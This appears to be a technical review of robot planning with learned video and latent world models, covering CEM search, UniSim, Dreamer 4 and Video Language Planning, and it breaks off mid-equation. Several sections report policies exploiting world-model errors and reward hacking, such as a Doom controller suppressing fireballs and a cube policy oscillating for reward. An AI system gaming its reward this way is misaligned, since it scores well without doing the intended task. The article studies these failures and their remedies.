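# Planning toward arbitrary goals with large pretrained video and action-conditioned world models

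## Planning with a learned model of the world

A world model is a learned network that predicts what will happen after an action. Given a camera picture of a table and a command that moves a robot's gripper five centimetres to the left, the network predicts the resulting scene. A robot can use these predictions to compare several actions before taking any of them, which engineers call planning. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back through control theory and the cognitive science of the 1960s, which proposed internal models as the basis of mental simulation. The training data is newer. Since 2023, researchers have pretrained world models on large collections of video before choosing a task, then used them to pursue goals specified only when the system runs, in the form of a picture of the desired outcome, a sentence or a reward. How freely a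 user can change the goal depends on where the goal enters the system and whether the predictions stay accurate for the actions a new goal requires.

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a world model. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that the term is applied even to video generators that have no notion of action, and suggests separating models that predict the effects of actions from simulators that only produce realistic footage. Hou and colleagues make a similar distinction. They write the general form of a world model as p(x₍t+1:t+H₎ | x₍t₎, a₍t:t+H−1₎, l), the probability of the next H states x given the current state, a sequence of actions a and a language instruction l. A model whose prediction depends on the actions is action-conditioned. This dependence matters more to a planner than image quality, because the planner can't compare actions if the model predicts the same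 video for all of them.

### Pictures or encodings

A video world model predicts the future state as images. A latent world model predicts only an encoding of the future scene, a long list of numbers of the kind a vision network computes from an image.

Joint-embedding predictive models, or JEPAs, are the best-known latent world models. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain how they work in *What drives success in physical planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* An encoder turns the current camera frame into an encoding z, and a predictor uses z and an action to predict the next encoding. Training reduces the squared difference between that prediction and the encoding of the next frame the camera recorded. If the encoder is trained at the same time, it can collapse, mapping every scene to the same encoding, which makes prediction trivial. *Robotic Video World Models*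 (2026) describes JEPAs as more resistant to collapse than earlier methods, though not immune. Terver and colleagues keep the encoder frozen, so the predictor has a fixed target.

Video keeps more spatial detail than latent predictions, and a person can look at it and see what the model got wrong. But planning with video takes a lot of compute, because a planner that weighs many candidate actions has to generate a full visual future for each one (*LaLa-World*, 2026). Developers of latent models have reported faster planning than with video generators, but *LaLa-World* notes that the systems they compared also differed in action interface, encoder, predictor size and training data. Latent models are probably faster, but it is less certain by how much.

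Either kind of model can predict further ahead by using its own prediction as the next input. The resulting sequence of predicted states is a rollout, and its number of steps is the rollout horizon. Planners usually keep the horizon short. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) gives two reasons: each extra step takes more computation and allows prediction errors to build up further.

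### The planning loop

A planner proposes several action sequences. The world model predicts the outcome of each one, and a formula turns each outcome into a number, the cost. The planner chooses the sequence with the lowest cost. The robot then acts, the camera records the result, and the loop starts again.

The goal sits in the cost. If the user supplies a goal image, meaning a picture of the desired outcome, a latent planner can encode it and use the distance between the predicted encoding and the goal's encoding:

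cost(a₁ … a_H) = ‖ẑ_H(a₁ … a_H) − z_goal‖²

Here ẑ_H is the encoding the model predicts after all H actions. Some systems sum absolute differences instead of squared ones. Setting a new goal only requires a different goal picture, which gives a different z_goal.

The planner also needs a way to choose which action sequences to evaluate. Even a six-step plan with a few numbers per step has too many possible values to search exhaustively. Most planners in this literature use the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples many action sequences from a bell curve, keeps the few that score best, fits a new bell curve to those, and samples again.

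In an invented example, a gripper stands 1 cm to the left of a block, and the goal is to move the block 8 cm to the right. A plan is one number, the length of a single push. The model correctly predicts that the block travels 1 cm less than the gripper, or stays put if the gripper moves away from it. The planner scores each push by the distance in centimetres between the block's predicted position and its goal, and lower scores are better. It starts with a wide bell curve centred on zero and samples six pushes per round.

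| Round | Pushes sampled (cm) | Predicted costs | Three cheapest | New centre and spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, −1, 2, 5, 7, 12 | 8, 8, 7, 4, 2, 3 | 5, 7, 12 | 8.0 and 3.6 |
| 2 | 3, 6, 8, 9.5, 11, 14 | 6, 3, 1, 0.5, 2, 5 | 8, 9.5, 11 | 9.5 and 1.5 |
| 3 | 7.5, 8.5, 9, 9.5, 10.5, 12 | 1.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1.5, 3 | 8.5, 9, 9.5 | 9.0 and 0.5 |

After three rounds, the search has closed in on a push of 9 cm, which is correct. It needed only eighteen predictions from the model, with no formula for the block's motion or the slope of the objective. Real planners use the same method, but with a separate bell curve for every number in the sequence and far more predictions. On Push-T, a benchmark in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block into place, Terver and colleagues sample 300 sequences per round for 30 rounds and keep the best ten each time, so one plan takes 9,000 predictions. At the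 end, some planners execute the centre of the last bell curve, and others execute the best-scoring sample.

Because both the model and the cost are differentiable, a planner can also use gradient descent to minimize the cost. When Terver and colleagues tried this, it worked very well on simulated arm tasks where the cost falls steadily on the way to the goal, but very badly on two-dimensional navigation, where the search got stuck in local minima. CEM with squared distance did best overall.

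In model predictive control (MPC), the planner plans several steps, the robot executes the first, and the planner plans again from the new camera image. Suppose the block must move 8 cm and the plan is three pushes of 3 cm each. The model predicts that the first push will move the block 2 cm, but the gripper slips and the block moves only 1 cm. The planner now searches again with 7 cm still to go. A robot that executed all three pushes without replanning would leave the block 1 cm short even if the other two went exactly as predicted. MPC is optional, and Terver and colleagues replan on one family of simulated tasks but execute the whole six-step plan on Push-T.

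### Visual foresight

Robots planned this way from camera images well before large video models existed. In *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, Finn and Levine (2016) had ten robot arms make 50,000 random pushes among hundreds of objects in bins, with no reward or task. They trained a video prediction model on the recordings. While the robot was running, a user set a goal by clicking on a pixel of an object and on the place where that pixel should go.

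The model predicted how pixels would move between frames, so it could also give the probability that the chosen pixel would land on the target. CEM searched for the actions that maximised that probability, using four rounds of 40 samples for the first plan and one round of 20 for each replan. Each plan covered only three steps, about 800 milliseconds, and the planner replanned roughly every 200 milliseconds. On objects absent from the training data, the average distance between pixel and target fell from 5.10 to 2.52 pixels, in images 64 pixels wide. A simple controller that used a calibrated camera to drive the gripper along the line from object to goal reached 3.19 pixels, so the planner's advantage on these short pushes was modest. One push failed because the model predicted that it would rotate an empty bottle, but the bottle slid along the table instead.

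In *Visual Foresight*, Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018) gave users more ways to specify goals. Users could click pixels, add a goal image, or provide a few example pictures of success, which the system used to train a classifier that scored predicted frames. If the planner instead scores predicted frames by comparing them with a goal image pixel by pixel, the arm and its shadow account for most of the difference. The planner then moves the arm to its position in the goal image and ignores the object, even if the model's predictions are perfect.

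Ebert and colleagues used one model for 16 tasks, ten of pushing and grasping and six of folding cloth. The object ended within 15 pixels of its goal in 75% of trials, compared with 18.75% for a scripted grasp-and-carry routine. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) explains that one model can handle many tasks because what it learns about physics applies to all of them and can be kept separate from the goal. The same paper reports that the robot worked over a bin with tilted edges that kept objects from falling out, and that its commands could not take it outside the bin, so users could choose only goals inside it.

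### Four ways to supply a goal

Visual foresight expresses the goal as a cost function and searches for actions that minimize it at decision time. V-JEPA 2-AC, a latent model from Meta, does the same with goal images (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025). It encodes the goal image, searches for actions with CEM, executes one action, and then replans. Such a system has no component trained to reach goals, and no policy, which is a network that maps what the robot sees directly to what it does. *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* (2026) describes this as the main advantage of planning, which needs neither policy learning nor a reward function. However, each decision requires thousands of predictions.

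The goal can also be a reward for training an agent inside the model. Ha and Schmidhuber did this in *World Models* (2018), which popularized the term in machine learning. They recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in a scenario of the video game *Doom* where monsters throw fireballs at the player, and trained a model to predict the next encoded frame and whether the player dies in it. Then they trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside the model's predictions, rewarding it for each time step it survived. The trained controller chooses actions immediately, without search, but it has learned only one goal. If the user wants something else, the world model may still be usable, but the controller has to be retrained. An agent that received varied goals as input during training can accept new ones later, to the extent that its training generalizes to them.

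In a third arrangement, the goal is an instruction, such as "go to the red door", given to an agent that acts in a generated world. Google DeepMind's Genie models generate such worlds. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes how the model encodes a starting frame, predicts the next encoding from an action, decodes it into a picture, and continues from there. The world model receives only the agent's actions, not the instruction. The range of possible goals therefore depends mostly on how many instructions the agent has been trained to follow, while the world model has to keep the world coherent wherever the agent goes.

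Finally, the goal can be a text prompt for a video of the goal being reached. Given "put the cup on the plate", a video generator produces footage of a robot doing so. Hou and colleagues treat the sentence as a high-level action that specifies which future should come about. A further network has to turn the video into motor commands. In the early systems this was an inverse-dynamics model, which infers the action that leads from one frame to the next. Newer robot policies, called world action models, generate the predicted future and the action together. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) surveys them and lists text-conditioned video generation among their foundations.

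A planner that searches can compare predicted failures with predicted successes, but a video generator prompted for a cup on a plate will tend to show a cup on a plate, whether or not the robot arm can put it there. *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* addresses this problem by using the video as a guide and searching for a sequence of states that stays close to it while remaining consistent with an action-conditioned world model.

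Of these arrangements, only searching for actions that minimize a cost function doesn't require a policy trained to follow goals. The inverse-dynamics network is also a kind of goal-following policy, with the next frame as its goal at each step.

### When a planner exploits the model's errors

Planning seems well suited to arbitrary goals because a planner, unlike a policy, doesn't need time and data to train for each new range of goals. However, the planner chooses the actions with the best predicted outcome, so it can choose bad actions when the model wrongly predicts that they will work.

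Three candidate pushes, A, B and C, would leave a block at different distances from a mark on the table. The model predicts the results of A and B almost exactly. C is a hard shove of a kind that is rare in the training data, and the model badly underestimates how far the block slides.

| Push | Block really stops | Model predicts | Goal at the mark: real cost | Goal at the mark: predicted cost | Goal 4 cm left: real cost | Goal 4 cm left: predicted cost |
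|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 cm left | 1.2 cm left | 1 | 1.2 | 3 | 2.8 |
| B | 2 cm left | 1.9 cm left | 2 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 |
| C | 5 cm right | 0.5 cm right | 5 | 0.5 | 9 | 4.5 |

With the goal at the mark, the real costs of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 5, and their predicted costs are 1.2, 1.9 and 0.5. The planner picks C because it has the lowest predicted cost, even though its real cost is the highest. This is exploitation of model error, in which the planner chooses an action because the model wrongly predicts a good outcome for it. The planner can't detect the error because it compares only predicted costs.

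If the goal is moved 4 cm to the left, the model's predictions stay the same, including the 4.5 cm error on push C. But C's predicted result is now bad, as is its actual result, so the planner picks B, which is the best choice. Anyone who tested the system only with this goal would have thought the model was good enough. The error does harm only when the goal makes the wrong prediction look attractive.

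*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes the predicted cost of an action as its real cost plus an error, c(a) = c_real(a) + ε(a). An error that all candidates share doesn't affect which one the planner chooses. If the model had overstated every cost in the table by 10, its average error would be enormous, but the planner would still choose the best action. Errors that differ between candidates can change the choice, and this problem grows as the planner scores more candidates, because each one is another chance for the model to underestimate a cost.

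*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formalizes this idea. It defines a model as exploitable, relative to a task and a set of policies, if the model ranks one policy in the set above another that actually performs better. A and C are such a pair when the goal is at the mark, but there is no such pair when the goal is further left. Exploitability therefore depends on both the model and the goal, so a developer cannot certify a model once for all future goals.

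The paper's general result is that, over the set of all policies, including those that change with time, every model that ranks policies differently from reality is exploitable, apart from degenerate cases. Even if the planner is restricted to a finite list of policies, the model may still be exploitable. But the definition counts every reversal in ranking, however small, so a model that swaps two nearly equal plans is exploitable even though the swap does its user almost no harm. The paper therefore adds a version of the definition that tolerates reversals up to a chosen size, and derives a planning horizon within which reversals stay within that tolerance.

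Ha and Schmidhuber found in early experiments that their controller exploited errors in its model of *Doom*. It moved in ways that kept the model's monsters from ever firing, and sometimes made a fireball that had begun to form disappear. These tricks don't work in the real game. The gap between scores in the model and in the real game depended on the amount of randomness in the model's predictions. With very little, the model's monsters failed to shoot whatever the player did, and the controller survived for an average of 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps in the model but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play. With more randomness, the score in the model fell to 918 and the score in the real game rose to 1,092. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the episode, attributes the exploitation to the agent's optimising against a neural network's quirks. Since this was a trained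 controller with no search at decision time, the episode also shows that any procedure that optimises hard against a model, not just a planner, can exploit its errors.

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms that help predict when to expect it. Support is how well the training data cover the actions a planner considers. Regret is how much worse the chosen action turns out than the best one available; in the table it is 4 cm for the goal at the mark and zero for the other. A world model tends to predict well near its training data and worse farther away. A new goal changes the cost function, which steers the search towards different actions, some of which may be rare in the training data.

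While collecting data, Ebert and colleagues found that random motions produced plenty of pushing and dragging but hardly ever a grasp or a fold, so the model had few examples to draw on when a user asked for an object to be lifted. They gave the robot a reflex that closed the gripper whenever it came close to the table, after which about a fifth of the recordings with rigid objects contained some kind of grasp. They also made the planner reject any sampled command outside the range of the training data. That check applies to each number in a command separately, so it can still accept a sequence of ordinary commands whose combination is new.

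## UniSim: training goal-directed agents inside a video simulator

In *Learning Interactive Real-World Simulators*, Yang, Du and colleagues (2023) trained UniSim, a single video world model, on robot recordings, videos of people at work, scans of buildings and captioned web images, then trained agents inside it. This data is far more varied than that used for visual foresight, which learned physics from robot arms pushing objects around in bins. The paper won an outstanding paper award at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference (AIhub's *Interview with Sherry Yang* (2024)). UniSim now matters mostly as the start of a line of work, because later models run faster and use more of the preceding video, and later papers report success rates on real robots.

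### One model for many kinds of action

The datasets describe actions in incompatible ways. A robot log lists motor commands, a cooking video has a label such as "cut carrots", and a photograph has only a caption. Yang and colleagues used a language model to convert all the text into lists of numbers, and appended the motor commands where a dataset had them. For building scans, they took two views from a panorama and used the camera positions to write an action such as "turn left". They treated each photograph as a one-frame video with its caption as the action. The mixture held about 800 million captioned images and 13 million internet videos, but only about 645,000 examples from real robots, so they sampled the small datasets far more often than in proportion to their size.

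UniSim is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a video remains. It learns

p(o₍t₎ | h₍t−1₎, a₍t−1₎)

where o₍t₎ is the next clip of 16 frames, h₍t−1₎ is the last four frames of the previous clip and a₍t−1₎ is the action. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the action and once without it, and combines the two:

ε = (1 + η) · ε(with action) − η · ε(without action)

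A larger η exaggerates the action's effect on the video. To simulate a long episode, UniSim takes the last four frames it generated, adds a new action and generates the next clip. Yang and colleagues show a simulation of eight successive instructions in which objects put away early on stay in place.

Internet data helped even with simulating interaction. Yang and colleagues measured the statistical distance between generated and real videos (lower is better), which was 211 for the full model and 308 without the internet data. Using one past frame instead of four raised the distance to 316. Increasing the model's size from 1.6 to 5.6 billion parameters helped less, reducing the distance only from 225 to 211, which they call "slightly disappointing".

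### A planner trained on relabelled episodes

The first control experiment used Language Table, a benchmark in which a robot arm slides coloured blocks around a table. Yang and colleagues wanted a network that takes an image of the table and a goal image and outputs the next instruction, such as "move the blue cube to the right". The existing recordings were short and typically showed the arm moving a single block, so they had no examples of rearranging several.

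Hindsight relabelling produces such examples from episodes that had no goal. It treats an episode's final state as the goal and trains the network on the episode's actions as a correct way to get there. For example, if three arbitrary instructions leave the green block in a corner and the yellow block beside the red one, a picture of that table becomes the goal image and the three instructions become the correct answer. UniSim generated 10,000 episodes, each following three to five scripted instructions. Yang and colleagues used them to fine-tune PaLM-E, a model that takes in images and text. The baseline was the same model fine-tuned on the original short recordings, with each recording's last frame as its goal.

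They tested both planners in the benchmark's ordinary physics simulator, with goals that moved three or four blocks. The planner wrote an instruction, a video model generated a clip of the robot following it, and an inverse-dynamics network turned the clip into motor commands. After five instructions they measured the share of the distance to the goal that the robot had closed:

(starting distance − final distance) / starting distance

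For the blocks that had to move, the planner trained on UniSim's episodes closed only 34% of the distance to the goal, compared with 11% for the baseline. For all blocks, the figures were 34% and 7%. The standard errors over five runs were 11 to 13 percentage points, so the evidence for an improvement is fairly weak. The paper also gives examples of the planner succeeding on a real robot, but no success rate.

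Relabelling is safer with real recordings than with generated ones, because a real episode is always a true example of how to reach the state it ended in. If UniSim generates a block sliding the wrong way, the planner learns a wrong instruction for reaching the resulting state.

### Reinforcement learning inside the video

The second experiment trained motor control. Yang and colleagues started with PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and taught it to imitate demonstrations: it sees the camera image and an instruction, and outputs a movement. Robot researchers call such a network a vision-language-action (VLA) policy. The same network learned to predict d, the number of steps left until the instruction is complete, and a frozen copy of it supplied the reward:

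reward = 0.05 × (d before the action − d after the action)

If the network predicts 30 remaining steps before an action and 28 after it, the policy receives a reward of 0.1. During reinforcement learning, UniSim generated the camera view after each action, and training made actions more likely if high rewards followed them. Each episode used an instruction drawn at random from the demonstrations.

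Over 48 tasks, success rose from 58% to 81%. On pointing tasks, which had few demonstrations, it rose from 12% to 71%. But Yang and colleagues judged success by watching rollouts inside UniSim, the model the policy had just trained against. Ha and Schmidhuber's *Doom* controller had passed that kind of test and then failed in the real game. The UniSim policy also ran on a real robot with no further training, and the paper shows it completing tasks such as moving a blue cube to a green circle. These examples show that transfer can happen, but not how often.

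Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing numbers in *World-Gymnast*, a follow-up co-authored by Yang. They fine-tuned a VLA policy inside a 600-million-parameter video world model, and GPT-4o judged whether each rollout succeeded. The policy attempted each task eight times, and training favoured the attempts that scored above the group's average. They then ran the trained policy on a real robot arm, 50 times per task, and compared it with the imitation policy it started from and with a policy trained by reinforcement learning in SIMPLER, a conventional software simulator.

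| Task on the real robot | Imitation only | Trained in SIMPLER | Trained in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The eggplant results are impressive because SIMPLER had digital copies of the exact test tasks, while the video model's training set didn't include those tasks. However, some of the gap may come from the different rewards used in the two training runs, since the all-or-nothing reward gave too little signal in SIMPLER.

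### Where the goal enters

In both UniSim experiments, the goal is an input to the policy. The simulator receives only frames and actions, and Yang and colleagues point out that it can stay the same for every task and work with any reward function. The policy is less flexible because the planner was trained on pictures of blocks on one table and the motor policy on instructions like those in the demonstrations. To have the blocks arranged without the arm ever crossing the middle of the table, a user would have to retrain the policy, whereas visual foresight would need only an extra term in its cost function.

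In exchange, the policy acts without a search. This was a big advantage in 2023, because a search would have had to generate many clips, each taking 256 denoising steps. Video Language Planning, covered in the next section, searches over generated video despite the computation this takes.

A policy can be retrained without using the robot. In World-Gymnast, a photograph and a sentence are enough to define a new training task, and Sharma and colleagues also trained the policy from a photograph of an unfamiliar scene before letting it act there. The training does need computing power, and their main runs took one to two days on four high-end GPUs.

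### What UniSim gets wrong

If an action makes no sense in the scene, UniSim changes the scene to fit it. Given the instruction "wash hands" for a tabletop robot, it turned the table into a sink or moved the view away from the robot until a sink appeared. Yang and colleagues would prefer that it detect that the action is impossible. The likely cause is that training clips labelled "wash hands" almost always show someone succeeding. An agent that can choose such instructions as actions could therefore collect rewards for things the robot cannot do.

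The four-frame history causes a different error. An apple placed in a drawer may be gone when the drawer opens again, because none of the frames UniSim receives still shows it. An agent then can't achieve a goal such as "bring back the apple" in the simulator, even though it is easy in reality. Yang and colleagues also report that UniSim was trained mostly on four types of robot and generalises poorly to others. Because it predicts only images, UniSim can't distinguish a gentle grip from a crushing one if both leave a cup looking the same.

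### Dreamer 4

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) of Google DeepMind trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of people playing *Minecraft*, a game about digging up materials and crafting tools from them. Its world model conditions on 9.6 seconds of past video and generates 21 frames per second on a single GPU. The agent had to learn to find a diamond without playing the game during training. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find one.

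First the world model learned to predict video from actions. Then outputs added to the model learned to imitate the players and predict the reward for each of 20 tasks. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the policy in the model's rollouts. Across 1,000 hour-long episodes in the real game, the agent made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. An imitation agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model made the iron pickaxe 11% of the time. Although diamonds were rare, no earlier agent had found one by learning from recordings alone. The test also took place in the real game, which, unlike UniSim's rollouts, doesn't share the world model's errors.

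The user supplies a goal by choosing one of the 20 tasks, and a fixed sequence of them leads the agent to the diamond. Hafner and colleagues gave the task to the policy but not to the part of the network that predicts video, so the task can change the predicted future only through the agent's actions. They also trained the policy partly on clips in which players accomplish one of the tasks, but kept those clips out of the video-prediction training "to avoid optimistic generations", since a model trained mostly on successful attempts would learn to predict success. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the policy close to its imitation of human players, and therefore close to actions that the data cover.

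People also played inside Dreamer 4's world model and could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. They completed five in Oasis, an earlier *Minecraft* model. After a player placed a few blocks, Oasis would generate large structures that the player hadn't built. Dreamer 4 still has a short memory, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change into other items.

Most of the model's training video didn't need action labels. With labels for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model got 85% of the benefit of full labelling on one measure of image accuracy and all of it on another. Unlabelled web video therefore looks like a plausible source of training data for such agents, although Hafner and colleagues leave that for future work.

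### The Interactive World Simulator

*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) uses small models of particular tasks. Their simulator generates stable video for more than ten minutes at 15 frames per second on one consumer graphics card. Each real-world task required about 600 episodes of undirected play, which took one person roughly six hours.

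A person steers the simulated robot with a hand-held device, and a policy learns to imitate the recordings, without reinforcement learning. With 100 demonstrations, a standard imitation method called Diffusion Policy scored 87.9% on average when the demonstrations came from the simulator and 90.3% when they came from a real robot. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of data are of similar quality. The scores for π0.5, a large pretrained policy, look less similar, at 73.1% with simulator data and 88.8% with real data, though each real-world score rests on only ten trials per task.

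They also used the simulator to test policies. The correlation between simulator and real-robot scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 across four tasks, and the simulator scores were slightly too high on three of them. The policies had learned from real demonstrations, so training had not rewarded them for exploiting the simulator's errors. The correlation could be much lower for a policy trained by reinforcement learning inside the simulator.

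### Policies that exploited the video

A policy did find such mistakes in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026), which trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its handle and lift it, entirely inside a video world model with 1.4 billion parameters. The policy started from scratch, with no human demonstrations to stay close to. The reward went up in two rollouts where the box moved in physically impossible ways. In one, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In the other, the hand stayed well away and the box slid towards it.

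Amigo and colleagues used the exploits to find which data the model lacked. They ran the exploiting policy on the real robot, recorded the box staying put, and retrained the model on the recordings. Seven rounds of this added 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 trials and imitation learning did so in 7 of 10, a difference too small to show which is better. Similar policies succeeded in 9 of 10 trials at both Push-T and pushing a cube into a goal with a four-legged robot. Policies trained in a smaller latent world model failed every real trial on all three tasks.

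In the cube task, a policy trained with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, also found a shortcut that didn't depend on errors in the video. It kept approaching the cube and backing away, because each approach earned a small reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the policy scores well on the reward as written without doing what the designer wanted. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* covers both problems with one theory, in which its result about reward hacking is a special case.

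Exploits can look much more ordinary than a teleporting box. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, show a video model generating a successful grasp for actions that miss the object on the real robot. Reinforcement learning then rewards the miss. They tried three remedies together:

- The model always receives the first real frame along with the recent generated ones, which keeps the scene from drifting.
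- Some rollouts start just before the difficult moment, often from a state where the policy has failed, so that errors have fewer steps in which to build up.
- After a first stage of training, the improved policy collects new recordings, and the model learns from those too.

On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks, average success rose from 40.5% to 69.5% for a policy that started with one demonstration per task. An earlier method that trained in a video model without the three remedies reached 50.9% and made no progress on the longest tasks. Reinforcement learning directly in the benchmark, also limited to 2,500 episodes, reached 44.6%. On a real Franka arm, the remedies raised success from 51.1% to 80.0%, but on the less precise AgileX Piper arm they raised it only from 15.5% to 28.9%. *WoVR+* (2026) extends the method to robots with several cameras and to longer tasks.

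*HaWMPO* (2026) reduces the reward for stretches of a rollout where the video model has hallucinated badly, while *RENEW* (2026) uses preference judgements to repair the model itself. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that a policy learn from a rollout only where the model has support. It adds that even then, only trials on the robot can show whether the policy will do better in reality.

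Such repairs are partly specific to the goal. The humanoid's seven rounds of data collection corrected errors exposed by a policy trying to lift one box, so training the humanoid to open a cupboard may require more robot data as well as more computing.

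## Video Language Planning: searching through generated videos

UniSim was used to train policies that then acted without it. A video generator can also produce the plan itself. *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniPi, which takes a camera image and an instruction and generates a video of a robot carrying it out. A small inverse-dynamics network then infers the actions from the video. In a simulation where a robot arm colours blocks in paint bowls and arranges them, UniPi was tested on instructions left out of training. It completed 60% of placing instructions and 46% of relative-position instructions, compared with 13% and 10% for the best of four methods that output actions directly. But UniPi generates only one video, which can take a minute, and in these tests the robot executed all the inferred actions without using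 new camera images.

### How the search works

Eight months later, Du, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Video Language Planning*, added a search over many videos. Their system, VLP, fine-tunes PaLM-E for two jobs. Given an image and a goal such as "group the blocks by colour", it proposes the next step in words. It also estimates how many time steps remain until the goal, much like the network that supplied the reward in UniSim. A text-to-video model predicts what each proposed step would look like. The search maximises

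H(x, g) = −(estimated steps from image x to goal g)

where x is the last frame of the plan. To plan a long task on Language Table, VLP does the following:

1. It starts two plans, both consisting of the current camera image.
2. For each plan it proposes four next steps and generates four videos of each, 16 videos in all.
3. It adds the video with the highest H to the plan, and continues from that video's last frame.
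4. Every five rounds it replaces the worse plan with a copy of the better one.
5. After 16 rounds it returns the plan with the higher H.

That makes 512 videos of 16 frames each, and takes about 30 minutes.

To execute the plan, a separate policy treats each frame as a goal image and outputs motor commands that bring the robot closer to it. Du and colleagues preferred this to inverse dynamics because reaching the next frame often takes more than one command. On the colour-grouping task, the policy completed 92% of attempts, compared with 80% for inverse dynamics. The intermediate frames helped, as the policy completed only 66% when given just the last frame of each clip.

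Video Language Planning (VLP) shortened the search to two rounds for the execution tests. The robot followed the first 16 frames, then VLP planned again from a new image. One attempt still took about an hour.

### What VLP achieved in 2023

Du and colleagues ran 50 attempts per task in the Language Table simulator and compared VLP with four systems. RT-2 is a vision-language-action policy from Google, and LAVA is a smaller imitation policy. Both learned to output actions directly from the long instruction. PaLM-E wrote the next step without predicting its result, and UniPi generated one video for the whole task.

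| Method | Move all blocks to one area | Group blocks by colour | Make a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP | 64% | 92% | 16% |
| RT-2 | 0% | 26% | 2% |
| LAVA | 22% | 2% | 0% |
| PaLM-E | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| UniPi | 0% | 4% | 4% |

Completion of the line task rose with more search. A single plan of one round with four videos never succeeded. Sixteen videos raised completion to 2%, a second round to 8% and a second plan to 16%.

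The video plans looked better than the robot's results. With the full search, 66% of the videos generated for the simulated line-making task reached the goal. But Du and colleagues counted a video as successful if any frame satisfied the goal, so a plan in which a block teleports into line could count. For real robots, they report success rates for the videos but only examples of the execution.

A VLP user can state any goal as a sentence, but the estimate of remaining steps has to work for that sentence too. On Language Table, this estimate was learned from about 20,000 recordings covering several hundred long tasks. Du and colleagues chose the three tasks in the table from these because a program could score them. VLP handled some new objects, including a rubber cupcake, but when asked for an octopus toy that wasn't in the training data, the video model gave the gripper octopus arms.

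### The filter against exploitation

H takes only the last frame of a clip as input, so its estimate can't reflect how the blocks reached their places. Du and colleagues warn that the search can "exploit irregularities in the dynamics model" (the video model) and so obtain estimates that are too good. They describe clips in which an important object teleports to where the goal requires it, and others in which the last frame hides the part of the scene that is still wrong.

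Video Language Planning addresses this by discarding any clip that lowers the estimated number of steps left to the goal by more than a fixed limit. The limit was 50 steps on Language Table and 15 for a two-armed robot that stacks dishes. The researchers chose the Language Table limit by generating plans at several limits and keeping the highest one at which long plans still looked physically plausible.

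An invented example shows what this does. The estimate for the current image is 120 steps, and the search compares three clips:

| Clip | What happens in it | New estimate | Improvement | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The gripper pushes one block into place | 95 | 25 | keeps it |
| B | Two blocks jump into place | 60 | 60 | discards it |
| C | One block slides into place untouched | 80 | 40 | keeps it |

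The filter removes B, the most blatant error, but the search then picks C, which is just as impossible, over A, which would work. A threshold on improvement limits the gain from any one false clip, but the search still selects the false clips with the largest gains within that limit.

The filter also stops working near the end of a task. When 40 steps remain, no clip can improve the estimate by more than 40, so a clip in which the last blocks jump into place will always pass. Replanning limits the harm because the next camera image shows the blocks still apart, but the search may well choose the same kind of clip again.

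Some errors don't affect the estimate. If the gripper passes through a block on its way to another, the last frame can look fine even though the plan fails. The filter can also discard good clips, such as one where a single sweep gathers four blocks. The amount of real progress possible in one clip depends on the task, so a threshold that suits one goal may be too strict or too loose for another.

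Du and colleagues don't report results without the filter, so it is hard to say how much it helped. They still saw objects appear, vanish and teleport in the finished plans. They suggest better video models, several camera views, and an estimator that takes the whole clip as input instead of just its last frame.

Later planners check the content of the clip. In *NovaPlan* (2026), a vision-language model rejects clips that are physically inconsistent or don't match the instruction, and the planner generates a recovery step when execution fails. This check could catch clip C if the model detects that nothing touched the block. The survey *Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes another check, used in EmbodiedSkills, that takes into account how much several independently trained models disagree about a candidate. Disagreement can expose a clip that only one model supports, but not an error that all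 of them share.

### Fitting a video to a feasible trajectory

Discarding bad clips works only if some good ones are left. GVP-WM, the method in *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models*, starts from a single video and repairs it. The user supplies a goal image. Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters, takes the current image as the first frame and the goal image as the last, and fills in the frames between them. GVP-WM then encodes every frame with the encoder of DINO-WM, an action-conditioned latent world model, and solves this problem:

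minimise λ₍v₎ Σ ‖φ(z₍t₎) − φ(z₍t₎ᵛⁱᵈ)‖² + λ₍g₎ ‖z₍T₎ − z₍goal₎‖² + λ₍r₎ Σ ‖a₍t₎‖²

subject to z₍t+1₎ = f(z₍t₎, a₍t₎) at every step

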